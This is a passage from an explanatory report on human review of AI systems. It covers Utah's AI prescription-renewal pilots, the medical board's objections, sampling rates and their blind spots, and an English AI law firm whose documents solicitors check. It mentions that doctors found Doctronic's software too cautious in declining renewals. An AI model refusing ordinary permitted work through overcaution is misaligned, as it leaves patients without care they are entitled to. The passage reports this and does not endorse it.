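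In October 2026 the state launched further pilots covering acne treatment and physical therapy after childbirth, and brought in outside evaluators (Fox 13, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026). These pilots carry more risk because the software assesses a new problem. For acne, two independent doctors must approve every prescription at first. To move past this stage, the company, Nolla Health, needs at least 95% agreement over hundreds of cases and no case in which the software ignored a rule that should have stopped it. Eventually doctors will check at least 10% of cases each month.

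A 10% sample can easily miss a modest fault. If the software handles 1,000 prescriptions a month and gets 10 wrong, the sample will include none of the 10 in about one month in three. If the reviewer catches only half the errors in the sample, the review will find no errors in about three months in five.

The rules for returning to full review also differ from Dodge's. According to the office's FAQ, the software returns to full review after a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event. An ordinary error in the sample does not automatically have this effect, and the FAQ does not list a model update as a trigger.

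That omission matters because the companies intend to change their software. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors had found it too cautious. Some patients would then get their medicine sooner, but the published agreement rates apply to the more cautious version. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, warned in *JAMA Health Forum* that once an AI system is in use, its vendor may change it significantly without the scrutiny it faced at the start. A rule that restarted phase one after any change to the model or its thresholds would address this, but it would require another 250 reviews in each group of medicines.

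### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the pilot, which the board had learned of only after it began. The board wrote that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. Without one, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

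The state refused the next day. It replied that the software does assess side effects, interactions and effectiveness, that patients must still see a clinician at regular intervals, and that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot was already operating at the standard of care. The last point defends only phase one, because a doctor would not review every renewal in a later phase. The case for sampling therefore has to rest on the results.

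The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported the board. It objected that human review under such plans becomes "episodic rather than continuous", and that doctors under pressure to work fast may approve renewals without thinking. It also wanted records showing when doctors override the software. Its two worries partly conflict, because if doctors only rubber-stamp renewals in phase one, continuing to review every patient would protect few of them. But rubber-stamping would also inflate the agreement rate, which Utah uses to decide when full review can end. Doctors questioned 9% of renewals, which suggests they were doing at least some checking.

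The law is also unsettled. *Is Utah's first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal*, from the University of Illinois College of Law, summarizes a *New England Journal of Medicine* article by Sara Gerke, Ravi Parikh and Glenn Cohen that questions the pilot's legality. Public Citizen notes that several legal scholars think software that prescribes by itself is probably a medical device and needs federal scrutiny. The Utah office answers that its agreements waive only state rules and leave the FDA's authority untouched, but that doesn't settle whether such software needs FDA authorization. The office adds that an agreement is not an endorsement or approval of the product, so it does not certify the system.

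The board and the office have since set up a joint working group. Doctronic was still in phase one seven months after launch. Its agreement was due to end in October 2026, and under the office's rules it can continue only if the office extends it.

### A law firm that checks its AI's letters

Garfield AI is an English law firm that helps businesses recover small unpaid debts. Its software writes the letters and court papers. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which covers England and Wales, authorized the firm in May 2025 after eight months of questions. According to the SRA, the software cannot propose case law, because language models are prone to invent it, and it takes no step without the client's approval. Named solicitors are responsible for everything it produces.

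Philip Young, the founder, checked every document himself at first, which the Law Gazette noted would not be viable if the business grew. He told Legal Futures, in *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, that he would move to a "risk-based sampling approach" once he was confident in the system. The firm has since reported its first court victory, according to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm*, but one win doesn't show how many of its documents contain mistakes.

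Risk-based sampling means reviewing a larger share of the cases where a mistake is more likely or would do more harm, such as disputed debts. It finds more errors per hour than random sampling but does not show how often the software is wrong overall. The firm could estimate that by adding a small random sample, as US laboratories must when they recheck cervical smears.

The client also approves every document, a check that patients in Utah do not have in the same form. A shop owner can see that a letter gives the wrong amount or the wrong date. But clients come to a law firm because they don't know the law, so they will rarely notice a missed deadline or a claim against the wrong company. A solicitor needs to sample documents to find those mistakes.

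### People whose case nobody reviewed

When a reviewer moves to a 5% sample, nobody checks the other 95% of outputs before they take effect. A wrong prescription among them can reach a patient even if the error rate is low.

A patient whose report nobody reviews may still be safer if the tool is better. In the hospital example, suppose a tool is wrong 2% of the time and a radiologist reviews every report and catches half the errors. Then 1% of reports go out wrong. With a tool that is wrong 0.2% of the time and no review, 0.2% go out wrong. But that improvement comes from the better tool, and the hospital could still review all of its reports. The case for sampling is that the time saved does more good elsewhere, for example by letting a radiologist read difficult scans sooner. Doctronic makes a similar argument about patients who stop taking a medicine because they cannot get a renewal in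 time, but Utah does not yet have the data to test it.

The patient also loses someone who knows the case. Every prescription in Utah's pilots carries a licensed doctor's name, and the company must have insurance that covers its AI's errors or be able to pay claims itself, so the patient has someone to sue even though the doctor may never have seen the request. That is fair to the doctor only if the doctor controls the software's rules and can stop it. The patient's usual doctor may not know about the renewal either. Doctronic told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that it leaves patients to inform their doctors, though it sends the data to a network that other doctors' record systems can use.

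Utah lets patients ask for a human doctor at any time, and pharmacists can refer a prescription renewal back to one. This protects people who suspect something is wrong, but it does little for a patient whose kidneys are slowly failing and who feels well, because neither the patient nor the pharmacist has a reason to involve a doctor.

When a reviewer finds an error, a company that keeps its records can search all its past cases for the same drug, condition and model version, and a doctor can then contact the patients concerned. Manufacturers often lack this remedy because they may be unable to trace every item they have sold. US cervical laboratories do a similar search of a woman's earlier slides, but a software company's search could cover everyone the same fault may have affected, including people whose cases no reviewer had sampled.
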